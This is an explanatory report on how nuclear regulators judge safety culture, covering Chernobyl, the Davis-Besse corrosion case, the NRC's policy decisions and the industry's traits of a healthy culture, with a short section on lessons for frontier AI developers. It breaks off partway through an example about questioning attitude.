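# Judging Safety Culture: Nuclear Regulators' Methods and Their Use for AI Developers

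## What safety culture means and why regulators look at it

Safety culture is the shared values and behavior that determine how much weight an organization gives safety against its other goals. In nuclear power, where the term began, those goals are usually output, schedule and cost. Much of a nuclear regulator's work is checking things against a drawing or a rule, such as the thickness of a pipe or the date of a test. Judging culture means asking whether the people who maintain the equipment notice when safety conflicts with something else they want, and what they do when it does.

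Five organizations come up repeatedly in accounts of how nuclear safety culture is judged in the United States and Britain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does the same job in Britain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that national regulators draw on. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the American operators, who founded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to evaluate one another's plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) lobbies for the American nuclear industry. A licensee is a company that holds a license to operate a nuclear site.

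### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test. That August, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, wrote a report on what it had heard. The phrase "safety culture" first appeared in that report, with little explanation. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. The panel expected every manager who read this to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of visible signs and questions that an organization could use to examine itself.

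In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operating staff, and INSAG found their account plausible. INSAG revised that view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Some of the acts it had listed as violations had broken no rule. For instance, no rule prohibited running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, though INSAG thought one should have. The control rods also had a design fault. Inserting fully withdrawn rods, which should stop the reaction, could at first strengthen it in the lower part of the core. Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type, had seen this in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. INSAG still criticized the Chernobyl operators, who couldn't reach the power level the test required, so they changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200 megawatts. But INSAG now found deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet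 organizations that designed, ran and regulated reactors.

Between the two reports, INSAG changed its account of who did what and why the reactor exploded, but it kept its finding of poor safety culture and even broadened it. The finding may have been right from the start, or the concept may be so loose that it fits most facts. Regulators have faced that second suspicion ever since.

Safety culture has no single agreed definition. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, a 2023 review of hospital research, counts more than 51. The IAEA, the ONR and the Swiss regulator all use organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's model of culture. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), Schein wrote that each profession had defined safety culture to suit its own goals, and that the result was "a lot of confusion".

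Definitions of safety culture differ on whether a plant can lack one. INSAG's definition describes only a good culture, so a plant either has a safety culture or doesn't. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, adopted in 2011, is similar in that it defines the term by a collective commitment to put safety ahead of competing goals. By contrast, the Swiss regulator, ENSI, says in *Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2016) that every company has a safety culture, just as every company has an organizational culture, and that companies differ in how far theirs serves safety. The Swiss usage is more convenient for inspectors because they can call a safety culture poor, or good in the control room and poor in the maintenance shop.

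### Three things that are easily mistaken for it

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a survey. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* notes that the idea is older than safety culture; the psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, although they differ in what one can learn from them. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, which describes a widely used hospital survey, calls the survey's results "climate" because a questionnaire gives a snapshot of perceptions and generally misses behavior, values and competence. Staff who have never seen a well-run plant may sincerely rate a mediocre one highly.

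A safety-conscious work environment is a workplace where staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC issued a policy on it in 1996, after managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had retaliated against whistleblowers. The agency inspects and rates power reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training text for inspectors, warns that people have often confused a safety-conscious work environment with safety culture, of which it is one part. Staff at a plant may all feel free to raise concerns, for example, but fail to report a leak because they have stopped noticing it.

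A company's written management system consists of the policies, procedures and assigned duties by which it intends to operate. ENSI regards the system as both a tool for shaping culture and a product of that culture. Regulators can read it, so they may be tempted to assess it instead of the culture itself. INSAG wrote in 1991 that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically". A year later, it reported that regulations for Soviet plants contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them.

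### Two plants with the same procedures

In a hypothetical case, two plants, North and South, have the same design and manuals. While each is shut for refueling, a technician finds that a backup cooling pump vibrates more than it did last year, though still within its limit. Under the procedure, the plant manager may postpone the repair until the next shutdown if an engineer's evaluation supports the delay. The repair would take four days, but each plant is due to restart in two.

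At North, the manager asks the engineer why the vibration has grown, learns that nobody knows, and keeps the plant shut. At South, the manager asks whether the engineer can support a restart on Thursday, and the engineer agrees and writes the evaluation. South has broken no rule. Its pump may run for another ten years, and careful managers rightly postpone plenty of repairs. An inspector who compares the paperwork will find both files complete. But North required proof that the pump was fit to run before it would restart, while South would have stayed shut only if someone had proved the pump unfit.

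Schein's model helps to say where in an organization such a difference sits. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) sets out its three levels:

- **Visible practices** (Schein's word is "artifacts") are whatever a visitor can see or hear: buildings, documents, the state of the equipment, how people behave in meetings. At South they include a complete and correct deferral form.
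- **Stated values** are what people say they support, such as goals, strategies and slogans. South's managers say that safety comes first, and they may mean it.
- **Underlying assumptions** are beliefs so familiar that their holders no longer notice them. South's might be that equipment is sound until someone shows otherwise.

In this model, assumptions have the most influence on what people do, and a mismatch between what a company says and what it does is a clue to them. The IAEA's examples are a company that praises teamwork but rewards individual competition, and one that calls safety a priority while its employees take risks to meet production targets. The IAEA also warns against the popular summary of culture as "the way we do things around here", because that phrase describes only the visible level.

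Regulators are badly placed to see much beyond visible practices. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2013) acknowledges that ordinary inspection, which checks compliance with rules, reaches only those practices. To learn about values, an inspector has to ask. ENSI suggests asking what criteria a manager applies when deciding whether to shut the plant for a leak, or how an employee explains the repeated failure of a component. The answers depend on how well people know their own values and how willing they are to reveal them to someone with power over the plant. Questions can't uncover assumptions that staff don't know they hold, so ENSI relies on conversation for these. Its specialists discuss an aspect of culture with a licensee and return several weeks later with hypotheses for the licensee to consider, without making a formal assessment.

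The other route downward is to pile up small facts until they form a pattern. The IAEA illustrates this with a sequence that begins with a broken printer:

1. Trainees at a plant complain that they have no printed course materials.
2. The inspector later reads that the training budget has fallen by a fifth, but the plant director has minutes to show that only logistics suffered.
3. Two recent operator errors turn out to involve people whose refresher training in radiation protection was late, although the delay did not directly cause either error.
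4. The training staff describe an overload: new courses, retirements without replacement, frequent absences and new quality-assurance procedures.
5. The regulator's own last annual report had already criticized the quality of training, and the licensee had responded by introducing those same quality-assurance procedures.

None of these facts would justify action on its own. Together they suggest that the company responds to problems with paperwork, which leaves fewer people to deal with them. This is an interpretation, and another inspector might conclude only that the training department had a bad year.

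### Why a regulator might care

Nuclear plants rely on layers of protection, so that if one fails another will hold. This works well as long as the layers fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards stand between a fault and an accident, and that each fails once in a hundred demands. All three will then fail together once in a million. If South's way of postponing repairs spreads to all of them and each starts to fail once in ten demands, all three will fail together once in a thousand. That is a thousand times more often than before, although each safeguard is only ten times worse, and equipment drawings would not show the cause. The NRC has long used the term "cross-cutting" for such matters (how people perform their work, how they find and fix problems, whether they feel free to speak up), because they affect every area of plant safety that it inspects.

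Regulators also look at safety culture because it can reveal problems early. A worn pump may go unnoticed until it fails, perhaps when the plant needs it, whereas a habit of asking engineers for convenient evaluations is visible years earlier. The IAEA says the purpose of assessing safety culture is to deal with hidden weaknesses before a plant's safety performance declines, while the licensee still has time to fix them.

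Accident investigations supply most of the evidence that culture matters. The NRC teaches its inspectors about Chernobyl, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the space shuttle Columbia. Staff at Davis-Besse found a large corrosion cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. Columbia broke up in 2003. Foam had come loose on earlier shuttle launches and done minor damage, so managers saw it as a familiar problem that posed no great risk, and they limited the inquiry when engineers suspected worse damage this time. William Magwood, head of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, wrote in the foreword to its *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) that the root cause of safety incidents is often a compromised culture rather than a technical fault or one person's mistake, and that this sometimes includes the regulator's culture as well as the operator's.

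An obvious weakness of this evidence is that investigators start from a disaster and work backward, and anyone who looks for poor culture after a disaster will probably find some. Commissions don't investigate plants that resemble South but never have an accident. The cases show convincingly how culture can defeat safeguards, but not how often a regulator could have recognized the danger beforehand, or how many false alarms it would have raised in trying.

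### Why a regulator might hesitate

A manager's outlook cannot be checked against a specification the way a pipe's thickness can. ENSI argues that there is no generally valid way to define the best culture, and that no instrument exists to measure many aspects of culture. It therefore does not judge a licensee's culture overall, and the IAEA likewise advises regulators not to call a culture good or bad. Two competent inspectors could disagree about South's manager, one seeing recklessness and the other an ordinary use of discretion. If the regulator then penalized South, the company could reasonably ask which rule it had broken.

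The more principled worry is about responsibility. By international agreement, the operator bears the prime responsibility for safety because it runs the plant around the clock, while the regulator only visits. A regulator that tells managers how to think takes over part of that responsibility. André-Claude Lacoste, then France's chief nuclear safety regulator, warned in 2002 that the biggest danger was for a safety authority to believe "that it knows how things should be done" and to force its model on operators.

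Assessing safety culture also risks damaging it. ENSI notes that people report fewer errors where reports bring punishment, and a licensee that expects a grade for its culture has good reason to rehearse for the assessment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency drew on nearly 50 interviews with experienced regulators and licensees in 13 countries and found broad agreement that respectful, cooperative dealings improve culture on both sides. Regulated companies can be expected to favor gentle regulation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the regulators'. The agency still accepts that cooperation does not suit every licensee and that regulators must sometimes be prescriptive.

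These objections apply strongly to a grade or a penalty for having the wrong values, but much less to a regulator that notices South's evaluation, asks how the manager framed the question, and inspects a few more postponed repairs. Those steps don't require a theory of the ideal culture or relieve South of its duties. In practice, regulators mostly take this second approach. ENSI follows up worrying signs with extra inspections. The NRC instructs its staff to draw conclusions about culture only from dedicated assessments by qualified people, never from a tally of inspection findings.

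### Why the question has reached AI companies

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They largely test their own models for severe risks and decide for themselves whether the results permit a release, under competitive pressure that resembles the pressure of South's restart date. Researchers looking for precedents have turned to nuclear power, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists a strong safety culture among the lessons they draw from it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes a developer's safety culture among the things that auditors could assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) more specifically advises auditors to look past the existence of safety policies and ask whether the company searches for hidden faults before they cause incidents. Some AI rules now mention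 "risk culture", a term borrowed from banking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of the lessons that earlier disasters hold for AI, cautions that culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate but does not carry those actions out. An AI developer whose staff care a great deal about safety still needs to know what to do, and it has far less experience to draw on than the manager of a nuclear plant, whose industry has decades of experience with equipment such as pumps.

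## How the NRC decided to look at culture after Davis-Besse

The NRC's staff propose policy, and a Commission of up to five presidential appointees votes on it. In 1998 the commissioners refused to let the staff assess plant managers or culture directly. In 2004, two years after workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the reactor's lid, the commissioners told inspectors to pay more attention to culture but again refused direct inspection.

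### The refusal of 1998

The NRC had been telling licensees for years that culture mattered. It endorsed the idea in a 1989 policy statement on the conduct of plant operations, two years after ordering the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room staff were sleeping on duty. According to the NRC's summary, its 1996 statement on the safety-conscious work environment also calls on licensees to deal with concerns promptly and tell whoever raised them what happened. But policy statements set expectations without creating legal requirements, so inspectors had little to cite if a licensee ignored one.

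The Millstone case showed how little the NRC could measure about a plant's culture. In September 1996, a team that had reviewed how the plant and the NRC handled employees' complaints recommended that the agency develop indicators of whether employees trusted their managers. The NRC had no survey for this purpose. An earlier team had proposed one, but in November 1994 the NRC's staff advised against it because of the cost and because the agency could order a licensee to run its own. It did so at Millstone, where a third party surveyed the workforce. L. Joseph Callan, then the head of the NRC's staff, wrote in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment* (1998) that this gave the NRC "some assurance" that the company was dealing with the problem.

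Outsiders wanted the agency to go further and judge managers themselves. In May 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and has since become the Government Accountability Office, recommended that every inspection program include an assessment of management's competence. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management*, gave the commissioners five options, with the staff's estimate of each one's prospects:

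| Option | What the NRC would do | Chance of success | Value as early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect plants and draw no conclusions about managers | High | Not applicable |
| 2 | Infer managers' performance from ordinary inspections | High | Low |
| 3 | Add inspections aimed at management performance | High | Medium |
| 4 | Inspect attributes such as safety culture against new regulations | Medium | High |
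| 5 | Assess managers' competence against new regulations | Low | Unknown |

Option 2 was existing practice with better guidance. The staff had already studied inspection records from eight nuclear facilities and concluded that they could draw inferences about culture from such records, but that these would probably not warn of decline in advance. Option 4 seemed likely to give the best warning, but starting it would take about 14 staff-years and $2 million. The NRC's lawyers saw significant legal issues in options 4 and 5, and the staff were unsure they could make a strong enough technical case for new regulations.

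The commissioners chose the part of option 2 that kept the existing practice. Their reply, *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998), which was sent to Callan that June, allowed the staff to go on inferring managers' performance from inspections and events. It barred them from using management performance in any early-warning indicator and cut off money for a more systematic method through fiscal year 2000. Its only argument was that inspections should focus on "performance-based" findings, meaning what happens at the plant. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998), Chairman Shirley Jackson had wanted the staff to report on possible indicators of safety culture, while Commissioner Nils Diaz had wanted them to stop drawing conclusions about managers altogether.

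The legal and technical doubts are a better explanation for the rejection of options 4 and 5 than for the rejection of option 3, which needed no new regulation and which the staff expected to succeed. Option 3 would have taken inspectors' time away from equipment, and the commissioners may have rejected it for that reason alone. They may also have thought that managers were not the agency's concern.

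Later that summer the commissioners considered a narrower question, whether staff felt free to speak up. Callan admitted that under existing guidance inspectors could spot a possible problem but could not confirm it or tell how far it had spread. A survey run by the NRC would have taken about $500,000 and a staff-year to develop, then eight staff-months a year. The Nuclear Energy Institute thought existing methods were adequate, and so did the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group with no commercial stake in light regulation. The commissioners voted two to one to continue case by case. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that Diaz would have ended the agency's independent assessments.

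### How the hole at Davis-Besse grew

The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran Davis-Besse, a pressurized water reactor on Lake Erie. The lid of the reactor vessel was made of carbon steel six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid and carried the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When such water leaks onto hot metal, it usually turns quickly to steam and leaves harmless dry crystals. If the acid stays wet, it becomes more concentrated and can eat through up to four inches of carbon steel a year, according to one industry estimate.

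GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) details what the NRC knew. In mid-1998, unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallon a minute to as much as 0.8. Most of it came from a faulty relief valve, which masked a smaller leak in the lid. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but leakage then settled at between 0.15 and 0.25 gallon a minute, more than twice the old level. The NRC did not press the matter because its limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallon a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

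Boric acid was also settling elsewhere in the containment building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers there, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned them 28 times, and FirstEnergy came to treat the job as routine maintenance. The radiation monitors' filters normally lasted a month, but they clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. They also collected rust, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors noted these problems in 1999 and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

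A FirstEnergy official later said that during the refueling shutdown of 2000 he showed one of the two NRC inspectors stationed at the plant a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember seeing the report. He told GAO that the photographs would not have alarmed him, because he did not know what the rust might mean and assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting. The restart schedule limited how much work the cleaners could do, and they left some of the acid behind, although FirstEnergy's records indicated that the lid had been cleaned.

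In the spring of 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several of the reactor's nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off and let the cooling water escape. That August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify a delay. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the refueling it had planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to enforce its ban on leaks from the reactor vessel, and it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down to inspect it.

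The staff also estimated the risk of waiting. They put the chance that a nozzle would fail and release coolant at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The agency's guidance for license changes generally ruled out an increase above 1 in 100,000. GAO's consultants thought the risk was even higher than the staff's estimate, because the calculation ignored corrosion. NRC officials defended the estimate as acceptable for a seven-week delay, and the agency let the plant run until February 16, 2002.

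After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles. In March they discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through all six inches of carbon steel, and only the stainless steel lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, still held back the water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

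### Good ratings and bad habits

Before the discovery, the NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, the agency rates each documented failure, or finding, as Green, White, Yellow or Red, in rising order of safety significance. It uses the same colors to rate statistics that the plant reports. Davis-Besse received only Green ratings, which were common. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Wells, 2006), GAO's later testimony to the Senate, reported that about 97 percent of more than 4,000 findings since 2001 were Green.

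The company's reputation affected how closely the NRC looked at the plant. Plants with a good reputation got fewer inspections and less discussion at the regional office, which was busy with troubled plants. The office had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year ending in June 1998, or from September 1999 to May 2000. The new process also kept minor matters out of inspection reports, so the leaks, which were within limits, no longer appeared in them after 2000.

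FirstEnergy counted human performance and management failures among the causes of the damage. An NRC task force reported in September 2002 that managers had dealt with symptoms, such as acid on the coolers, without finding the source. They had also tolerated degraded equipment for years and asked too few questions about the lid. Mainly because of cost, the company had put off for more than a decade a modification that would have given workers a better view of the nozzles. The task force did not use the term "safety culture", and none of its 51 recommendations called for a way to assess it.

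Meanwhile the NRC was judging the culture of this one plant. The panel overseeing the repairs required FirstEnergy to assess its safety culture and then inspected the company's efforts to improve it. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17 percent of workers still believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. Culture was one of the last matters settled before the NRC approved a restart in March 2004. As a condition of the restart, the NRC required outsiders to assess the plant's culture every year for five years.

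### GAO's recommendation and the NRC's objection

In May 2004, GAO urged the NRC to develop a method for assessing safety culture at all plants, using indicators and inspection evidence about a licensee's performance and its organization. The agency could gather the evidence in routine inspections, separate assessments or both. GAO reasoned that a regulator that looks only at results may see nothing wrong until a licensee breaks a rule, and by then conditions may already be dangerous. It also noted that Canada, Finland, Britain and other countries already assessed plants' safety culture or reviewed licensees' own assessments. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety also wanted the agency to resume work on a method.

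The NRC disagreed, saying that it was not responsible for managing plants and that direct involvement in the parts of a licensee's operations that might give early warning "crosses over to a management function". GAO replied that it wanted the agency to analyze data for signs of change, without prescribing how licensees ran their plants.

GAO had the stronger argument, because watching managers does not mean taking over their duties. The NRC had also just delayed a restart partly because of culture, so it evidently accepted that it could judge a licensee's culture after a near-disaster. The harder question was whether it could do so at a plant with no serious findings.

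### The decision of August 2004

On July 1, 2004, the staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-04-0111, with a new set of options. Schoenfeld and Jarriel (2005), in *Background and Status of Safety Culture Initiatives*, a presentation by NRC staff, listed the ones that the commissioners refused:

- a process for inspecting safety culture systematically, which could lead to further action by the agency
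- NRC surveys of licensees' staff
- an assessment process run by the industry, with NRC oversight
- criteria for stepping in when culture or the freedom to raise concerns was declining and the licensee had failed to act
- work with other countries on objective indicators
- a broader version of the 1989 policy statement, or new guidance to promote it through self-assessment.

The commissioners approved wider use of the cross-cutting areas, which were already part of the Reactor Oversight Process. In their August 30 reply to the staff (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*), they told inspectors to rely on their own observations and on indicators the NRC already had. They also called for better training and for tools that would produce "more objective findings," and asked whether "Safety Management" might be a better label than safety culture.

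The commissioners also added a step for plants that were performing poorly. The NRC sets its level of oversight with a table called the Action Matrix, whose columns run from 1, for routine inspection, to 5, for unacceptable performance. When a plant reached column 3, the staff would have to decide whether it needed a specific evaluation of its safety culture.

Critics had called the NRC's oversight before 2000 overly subjective, and the agency had designed the process that replaced it to be more predictable. Inspecting culture risked reviving that complaint. Wells reported that by 2006 some industry officials were calling even the limited changes overly subjective.

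A public meeting in October 2005 produced ten possible approaches. The staff dropped five of them, including a full inspection of culture and a short survey, because they appeared to conflict with the commissioners' instructions. The Commission approved the remaining plan in December by three votes to two, with Diaz, by then the chairman, voting against it, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2005). The resulting program began in 2006.

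### Would a culture inspection have caught it?

The inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the leakage, the clogged filters and the rust, but they did not know what these meant. Others at the NRC might have. The agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and an internal memo of 1994 had concluded that a cracked nozzle could lead to corrosion of the lid. Yet the regional inspector who oversaw the company's work on the lid in 2000 had not heard of the agency's own bulletins and letters on the subject. The NRC also had a procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programs, but it rarely used it and dropped it in 2000. On this evidence, a corrosion specialist would have helped the inspectors more than an organizational psychologist.

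Ignorance of corrosion was one reason nobody followed up. The inspectors also trusted FirstEnergy's management to find and fix whatever was wrong. The NRC had based that trust on good results, the indirect approach the commissioners had chosen in 1998, and it led the agency to look less closely. A culture inspector could have tested this judgment of management without knowing metallurgy, by asking why workers kept cleaning the same coolers or why a useful modification had waited ten years.

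But that inspector would have had to be at the plant. If the NRC had sent culture teams only to plants that gave cause for concern, Davis-Besse would have been near the bottom of the list. Only periodic inspections of every plant would have included it. Even then, the coolers and the postponed modification stand out largely because everyone now knows about the hole. Inspectors could also have found old repairs and dirty filters at plants with sound reactors.

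The 2004 decision does poorly on the same test. Davis-Besse had only Green ratings, so it would not have reached column 3 and the new step would not have applied. Wider use of the cross-cutting areas would have helped only if inspectors had written findings, but they had considered the leaks too minor for that.

Some less conspicuous changes addressed what had happened at Davis-Besse more directly. After the task force reported, the agency required resident inspectors to screen every problem that a licensee entered in its corrective action program, the system it uses to record and fix problems. The NRC's *Improvements to the Reactor Oversight Process* also describes a review every six months for trends, including repeated maintenance, as well as checks on postponed modifications and walks through the containment building during shutdowns. These changes would probably have brought the 28 cleanings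 to an inspector's attention, but GAO expected the closer oversight of corrective action programs and reactor lids to take at least 200 more hours of inspection per reactor each year.

The inspector would still have had to recognize what the cleanings showed about the company. According to Schoenfeld and Jarriel, the staff reviewed the NRC's existing inspections in 2005 and found that they covered resources, problem-solving and the conduct of work extensively, but a questioning attitude only indirectly. The task force had found that attitude lacking among FirstEnergy's senior managers.

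## Writing down the traits of a healthy safety culture

Inspectors can't look for a questioning attitude until someone has described what one looks like at a power plant. The IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, tried to do this in 1991. The American nuclear industry and the NRC later wrote their own lists of traits, and in 2014 the NRC published a list that both had agreed on.

### INSAG's 143 questions

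INSAG had defined safety culture partly in terms of attitudes, which nobody can inspect, so it assumed that attitudes have visible effects and looked for these at three levels. Executives set policy and provide money and staff. Managers assign duties, train people and decide what to reward. Individuals contribute a questioning attitude, a careful approach to work and good communication.

The IAEA's 1991 report ends with 143 questions for judging a particular organization. Some call for a fact, such as how much of a shift leader's time goes on administration. Others call for an example, such as a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety. A company can't answer those with a policy document. A few questions only restate the problem, such as whether control room staff "show a watchful and alert attitude at all times". INSAG meant the list to provoke thought, not to serve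 as a yes-or-no checklist. It addressed 22 of the questions to governments and regulators, including one on whether the regulator's budget has kept pace with the industry.

The IAEA (1998) still thought that nobody had adequately summarized what a safety culture looks like in practice. INSAG tried again in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (September 2002), this time grouping its questions under six main headings: commitment from the top, use of procedures, conservative decisions, reporting, challenging unsafe acts, and learning. One question is whether staff report enough near misses, since research has found that these usually outnumber actual events by at least ten to one.

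Such counts are easy to misread, because a plant appears to have more failures when its staff start to report more freely. INSAG warned regulators that overreacting to the increase could stifle the reporting. It also cautioned that indicators of culture are hard to measure reliably, and wrote that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated".

The 2002 report also describes a plant's decline in five stages: overconfidence, complacency, denial, danger and collapse. Overconfidence comes from good results and praise from outside evaluators. In the complacency stage, minor events begin to occur, the plant reviews them inadequately, and managers delay or cancel some improvements. INSAG wanted the decline to be recognized no later than early in the denial stage. Davis-Besse fits this account well. But an overconfident plant and an excellent one have the same good results, so the first stage is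 hard to recognize at the time.

INSAG's reports are only advice, but in 2016 the IAEA published formal requirements on leadership and management (GSR Part 2). They require everyone from senior managers down to foster a strong safety culture. Senior managers must also regularly commission assessments of that culture, including independent ones. A regulator can check this second duty far more easily, because it can confirm whether an assessment took place. The IAEA (2025) has also drafted a guide on how to meet the requirements.

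### The NRC's nine traits

INPO, the American operators' own organization, responded to Davis-Besse in 2004 with *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. An industry advisory group had drawn up eight principles:

- Everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety.
- Leaders demonstrate commitment to safety.
- Trust permeates the organization.
- Decision-making reflects safety first.
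- Nuclear technology is recognized as special and unique.
- A questioning attitude is cultivated.
- Organizational learning is embraced.
- Nuclear safety undergoes constant examination.

The NRC made a separate list for reactors in 2006. The NRC's *Information on the Changes Made to the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006) explains that the agency used INSAG's definition of safety culture and adjusted its own terms to resemble the industry's. The NRC's *Safety Culture Components* (2006) says a working group required each item to be unambiguous, within the agency's authority and visible through existing inspection techniques. These criteria made the list practical but excluded anything inspectors couldn't already see.

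In 2008 the commissioners asked for a policy covering every license holder, including hospitals and industrial radiographers, and security as well as safety. At one nuclear plant, security officers had been sleeping on shift. In February 2010, power companies, medical and industrial users of radioactive materials, INPO, the Nuclear Energy Institute and members of the public met at an NRC workshop and agreed on a definition of safety culture and eight traits.

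The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) adopted both. It defines nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to putting safety ahead of other goals, to protect people and the environment. INSAG's definition had made safety an overriding priority without mentioning the goals it might conflict with. The NRC also explained that a trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that appears particularly when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost.

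The NRC's staff added the ninth trait, questioning attitude, after the workshop because they thought the list should address complacency. An INPO study had found strong support for it among plant workers. The workshop's omission of this trait is odd, because it was already in INSAG's report and INPO's principles. According to the NRC (2010), participants had also proposed it before they settled on eight traits.

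### A common language

American plants now had to work with several sets of terms for safety culture. INPO had its principles, the NRC had one list for reactors and another for all licensees, and the IAEA had its own set of characteristics. If an inspector and a plant's own reviewers filed the same weakness under different headings, neither could easily tell that the other had found it. The NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* records that the industry asked for shared terms for the agency's inspections and the industry's own assessments.

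A panel from the NRC, INPO and the Nuclear Energy Institute worked on this at four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. The panelists sorted existing terms and examples under the nine traits and decided that a tenth, decision making, was equally important. They then divided the ten traits into 40 attributes and wrote examples for each. The NRC published *Safety Culture Common Language* in March 2014. INPO had already issued the same language under the title *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, with tables that match the new terms to the older lists.

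The table shows all ten traits, each with one of the more checkable examples, in shortened form.

| Trait | Meaning | An example from the common language |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show commitment to safety in what they decide and do | Senior managers have the safety effects of postponed work rigorously evaluated |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff promptly find, evaluate and correct safety issues | Staff enter near misses in the corrective action program |
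| Personal accountability | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety | Workers raise concerns at the briefing before a job |
| Work processes | Planning and control of work maintain safety | Components have clear and accurate labels |
| Continuous learning | People seek out and use ways to learn about safety | The plant changes its procedures in light of events elsewhere |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation | Staff can take a concern outside their chain of command |
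| Effective safety communication | Communications keep a focus on safety | Shift handovers include the information needed for safety |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect permeate the organization | Staff do not tolerate bullying |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions | Staff stop work when a procedure is unclear |
| Decision making (added to the nine) | Decisions that affect safety are systematic, rigorous and thorough | A designated operator on each shift decides whether equipment is fit for use |

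The decision-making trait covers the difference between the two hypothetical plants, North and South, whose managers had to decide whether to restart with a vibrating pump. One of the trait's attributes is a "conservative bias", which means that people should prefer prudent choices to those that are "simply allowable" and should establish that an action is safe before going ahead, rather than stop only if it is proven dangerous. An assessor could therefore criticize South's restart even though it was allowable. Under the nine traits of 2011, the assessor would have had to criticize it less directly, perhaps as a weak questioning attitude.

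A licensee will find it hard to dispute terms that its own industry helped to write. But helping to write them also gave the industry a say in the standard its regulator would use, and it may have kept out things it disliked. Even with shared terms, two assessors looking for "trust" may disagree about whether a plant has it.

### Questioning attitude, from definition to evidence

The common language leads from an abstract trait toward something that an inspector could see. For questioning attitude, the steps are:

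1. **Trait.** People avoid complacency and continuously challenge existing conditions and activities, to find discrepancies that might lead to error.
2. **Attribute.** The trait has four attributes. One of them, "Challenge the Unknown", is that people stop when conditions are uncertain, and evaluate the risks before they proceed.
3. **Example.** Staff thoroughly investigate an abnormal reading before they continue, instead of assuming that the instrument is faulty.
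4. **Evidence.** Suppose that a water-level gauge drops unexpectedly during a test. An inspector can find out from the log and the crew whether they paused the test, compared the reading with a second gauge and called a technician, or simply wrote "faulty gauge" and carried on.

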